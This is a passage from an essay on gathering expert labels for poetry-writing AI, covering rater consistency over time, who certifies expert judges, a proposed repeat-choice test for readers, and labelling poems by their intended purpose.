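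The experts may have relied on habits they couldn't put into words. They also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have made up reasons for decisions they had reached another way. But the researchers tested only one small model and one editing method, and a better model might have made more use of the criteria.

This seems to conflict with the finding that expert selections are relatively easy to capture, probably because Spangher and colleagues looked for criteria that predicted the choices of whole fields, while Lin and colleagues asked individuals to explain their own choices. A developer writing a rubric should check it against a panel's actual choices before trusting the panel's explanation of them.

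The experts also rescored some of the proposals about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% were unchanged, 37.5% rose by a point, and 25% fell by a point. The experts' standards seemed to shift, though the changes could also be random variation. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds.

Preference labels may change less over time than scores. A judge who becomes more generous to every poem will give higher scores but still choose the same poem from each pair. Developers could check this by giving judges some of the same pairs again every few months.

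Letting experts discuss their disagreements might make their labels more consistent. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. With poetry, however, discussion could lead everyone to adopt the most confident judge's taste. Judges should first label the poems separately, so the developer can see what the discussion changed.

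### Who certifies the experts

A developer who hires experts has to trust someone's opinion of who is an expert. A university or professional body may certify people who learned its own approach. A company that sells expert labels, as the publisher of Hemingway-bench does, gains from certifying more people. Developers who pick the experts themselves may choose judges who agree with them. This is acceptable if the judges are meant to extend the developers' taste, but Coyne warns against presenting such labels as independent expert judgment.

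Years of experience are not enough to qualify someone as an expert rater. Many of the wine judges who failed a repeat-tasting test in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) had long careers in the wine industry.

A similar test for readers would have to be fairly long. Suppose a candidate judges ten pairs of poems twice and passes by making the same choice both times on at least nine pairs. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing, but someone who repeats 85% of their choices has only a 54% chance. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 30, the guesser's chance falls to about 0.1% and the more consistent reader's rises to 97%. The two sessions should be far enough apart that candidates don't remember their answers.

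The test should also include poems with a spoiled line, to check what candidates notice. Whoever chooses the poems and spoils the lines will influence who passes. If all the poems are modernist, the test will mostly certify readers of modernist poetry.

An organisation that doesn't sell labels should probably run the test, with poems from people in several traditions. The test should be open to anyone, including readers without a degree. Publishing separate results for each kind of poem would let a developer hire a good judge of ballads without assuming she is also good at judging sonnets. The test would certify skill at reading a kind of poem, but the developer would still have to decide whether its users want that reader's taste.

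### Enjoyment, teaching and trained readers

If a reader asks for a poem about a goldfish to read for fun, her own choices should count most, followed by those of people who like similar poems. A bad guess does little harm, since she can ask for another.

Someone learning to appreciate difficult poetry needs help from people who already do. But an AI tutor trained only on those people's favourites might start with a poem so hard that the student gives up. Trained judges are better placed to choose which poems the student should eventually be able to read, while other learners' responses can help decide the order in which to teach them. The developer should also check what students choose to read after the course, to see whether they have come to like the poems.

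When a trained community will judge the result, as when a poet wants help with a magazine submission, the most useful labels come from the magazine's editors or people who can predict their decisions. Whether the editors accept a poem is a fact, so the surprisingly popular rule could apply even if there is no fact about which poem is best. Old acceptances would become less useful as the editors' tastes changed, which might happen faster if they received hundreds of model-written poems in last year's style.

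The same person might ask for all three kinds of help in a week, so sorting users into "lay" and "expert" would often give them the wrong kind of poem. Developers could instead tell raters what each poem is for and record that purpose with the label. A reward model could then learn that a poem suits a birthday card but not a poetry magazine.
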